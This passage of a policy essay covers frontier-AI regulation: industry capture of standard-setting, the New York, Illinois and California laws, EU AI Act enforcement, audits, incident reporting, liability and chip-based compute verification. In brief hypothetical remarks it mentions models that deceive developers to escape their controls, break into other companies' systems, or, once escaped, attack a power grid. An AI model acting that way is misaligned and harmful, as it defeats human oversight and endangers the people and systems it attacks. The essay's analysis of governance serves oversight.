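Established companies can also capture the process that sets the standard. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers were not immune from an antitrust claim. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know things the state needs to know, but their employers have a stake in the result. Limiting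 the groups to advice and leaving the decision to the agency helps limit the risk of capture.

### Statutes and regulators

A statute can require developers to follow common rules, while an industry body or a voluntary verifier can only encourage them to. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but it called for compulsory disclosure because not all developers provided enough consistent information.

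Several laws now exist, but in December 2026 most of their enforcement powers were new or had not yet begun.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January 2026 | $1 million |
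| New York's RAISE Act | Begins in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Begins in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The three state laws are very similar, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without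 meaningful supervision, or evades human control.

New York and Illinois also make it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. This gives a company's promise legal force, but the company still decides what to promise. Anthropic could drop a pledge like the one it made in 2023 if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that worries about penalties may also promise less from the start. The laws partly limit this by requiring every framework to cover certain subjects, but they leave the risk thresholds to the developer.

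Illinois goes further than the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements for frameworks, reports and honest statements, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits. A shortage could make auditors more independent, since they could easily replace a lost client, but it could also leave developers choosing among inexperienced firms.

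Developers can limit what the audits reveal. A developer can forbid its auditor to take notes or remove documents. It must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but it can redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state receives the redacted version too. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, so readers can tell what sort of information is missing. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so investigators may be able to obtain it later.

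The laws also require developers to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, but they define incidents narrowly. If a model breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic harm, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to escape its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in as serious as the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported.

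The Illinois act gives employees some protection. A developer may not retaliate against staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the state, a federal authority or a suitable manager. It must also give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. But the act doesn't list outside evaluators as protected recipients, so it would not clearly cover employees like the two who believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with evaluators, though other whistleblower laws might.

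The fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and one with $20 billion does so every 26 minutes. In the earlier game between two developers, a fine of 3 units in a market of 10 could persuade each to wait if it trusted the other to wait. If the whole market is worth $1 billion, the equivalent fine is $300 million, or 100 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. The state fines alone are therefore unlikely to deter a profitable breach, though bad publicity after an official finding might be a stronger deterrent.

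The EU's penalties are much closer to the required size. For a company with worldwide revenue of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to demand documents and to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a systemic risk, which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

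By December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months. Early cases will show developers how likely the Commission is to use them. Developers may press European governments not to enforce the rules strictly, especially if withdrawing a popular model would upset customers.

These laws also apply to companies based elsewhere. The EU's rules cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, and New York's cover models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Losing access to a large market can be a severe sanction, but it has little effect on a company that doesn't want to sell there, and a dangerous model can harm people in places where nobody sells it. A state with a smaller market than the EU's also has less leverage.

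American state laws also face a federal challenge. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes an executive order by President Trump that authorised federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws the administration considers harmful to innovation. But the states' laws have support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes for the Illinois bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The Illinois act also lets developers follow a federal rule instead if that rule is at least roughly as strict and includes independent audits, though the White House accord would not qualify as it stands.

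### Changing a rule that has become outdated

All three state laws depend on a threshold that could become outdated. Suppose improved methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years. It would be just as dangerous, but it would fall well below the threshold. (The laws do count later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't escape them by splitting the training into stages.)

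New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services some power to update the state's rules for AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. The office can require developers to report or publish more, for example after an incident, but the computing threshold is set by statute, and the office's general power to make rules may not be enough to change it. Illinois relies more on its legislature. Starting in 2029, officials must send the legislature a yearly report with any changes they recommend. In the EU, the European Commission can change the threshold itself.

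A rule that officials can change easily is also easier for companies to weaken, because lobbying one office takes less effort than persuading a legislature and attracts less attention. Large developers will fund New York's office through a separate budget, but the law divides the cost among all of them, so no single developer can threaten to withdraw its funding. Legislatures can also be pushed to weaken rules. Governor Hochul said the original act imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and she signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought it closer to California's law.

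### One failed test under two designs

Suppose a large developer tests a new model in 2028 and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The result is worse than the developer's own framework permits. The developer releases the model anyway and leaves the test out of its public report, and so far nobody has been hurt.

In Illinois, the case would go as follows:

1. The law requires the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results no later than the release. The omission breaks that rule, the release breaks the developer's framework, and a public assurance that the model is safe may be an unlawful false statement.
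2. Since there has been no injury and the model didn't deceive anyone, the developer probably doesn't have to report an incident within 72 hours. The state would first hear of the test from an employee or the annual audit, which might take place months later.
3. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs. If it finds the test, it must describe any material breach in its report and explain the reason for it.
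4. The developer must publish the report, but it could argue that details of the test would help someone build a weapon. It could redact them if it explained why.
5. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. If a court counted three violations and treated two as later ones, the maximum would be $7 million.

The developer might defend itself at the first step by calling the failed test an informal experiment, because the duty to publish covers assessments carried out under its framework. Much would therefore depend on what counts as an assessment under the framework, which the developer writes. The ban on false statements would still apply, unless the developer made its statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The act also doesn't give the attorney general a specific power to stop the release.

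Under SB 813 alone, California's system of private verifiers would deal with the same test differently. (A separate California transparency law also requires reports from the developer.) A developer that feared a bad result could hire no verifier, or hire one for a task that didn't include biological risks. If a verifier found the test, SB 813 wouldn't require it to tell the state or the public. The verifier's annual report to the state covers its methods, funding and independence. The state could end the designation of a verifier that misrepresented the result, but it couldn't use SB 813 to penalise the developer for the release.

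In Hadfield and Clark's original design, the developer would need a licensed firm's approval to operate. The firm could withhold approval until the developer fixed the problem, which would be a stronger sanction than Illinois's fine and would come before anyone was hurt. California adopted the proposal's checks on the verifiers but not the part that would bind developers.

### Liability and general law

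Someone harmed by an AI model could sue even if no AI law covered the relevant test, because courts can apply ordinary rules on negligence or defective products to cases legislators didn't foresee. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, so a developer that hides a failed test risks having a jury read about it after an accident. That risk gives the developer a reason either to disclose the result or not to run the test. Lawmakers can prevent developers from skipping the test by making it compulsory.

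Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an early release would earn a developer $200 million, but a failed test implies a 1% chance of a disaster costing $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so the release isn't worth the risk to society. If the developer has only $10 billion to lose, its expected liability is $100 million, so it gains by going ahead. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer with enough money to cover the loss would charge for the risk or refuse to cover the release.

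Victims also have to show what caused their injury. That may be easy if a model's maker left a clear record, but much harder if an attacker combined advice from several models with information from elsewhere. Neither New York nor Illinois allows private lawsuits for violations of its AI act.

Public agencies can use general law before anyone is injured. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised safety tests it had skipped, even though the developer's original promise was voluntary. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation, which is not a finding that any company broke the law. California's attorney general has gone further by suing OpenAI.

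Under its general powers, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, then seek fines if the company disobeys. This is slow, but it is one of the few ways to attach consequences to promises that no AI law covers. Like the state frameworks, it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because it is harder to prove deception when a company says it "takes safety seriously" than when it names the tests it will run.

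### Agreements between states

A national law can't stop a developer in another country from racing ahead, so a government may refuse to restrain its own companies. Governments could agree on a shared limit, but they would face Hobbes's problem, because no authority above them could enforce it. Their main sanctions would be trade restrictions and the threat to stop complying themselves.

Arms control shows that rivals can inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could check what came out without learning everything that went on inside. The treaty also shows the limits of withdrawal as a sanction. After accusing Russia of violations for years, the United States withdrew in 2019, which ended the ban for both sides.

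*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify compliance with limits on training AI models. The chips in large data centres would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were working on, and developers would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched the runs the developer had declared.

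The inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run. If each of those chips holds evidence of the run, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the developer has 100,000 chips or a million. But sampling can't find a run in an undeclared data centre. Governments would also have to track advanced chips from the factory onwards and trust that nobody had tampered with the chips' records. The system would take time to build, because inspections can't begin until the chips are able to save the fingerprints.

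Even reliable inspections would check only the amount and kind of training, not whether a company had tested the resulting model carefully. If better methods made a smaller training run just as dangerous, every government in the agreement would have to accept a lower limit on training, and a country that expected to gain from the old limit could refuse.

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American announcement also included a channel for AI incidents. If an escaped agent attacks a power grid, both governments have a strong interest in learning quickly that it was an accident. Exchanging warnings is therefore close to a coordination problem, while a limit on training would be a social dilemma.
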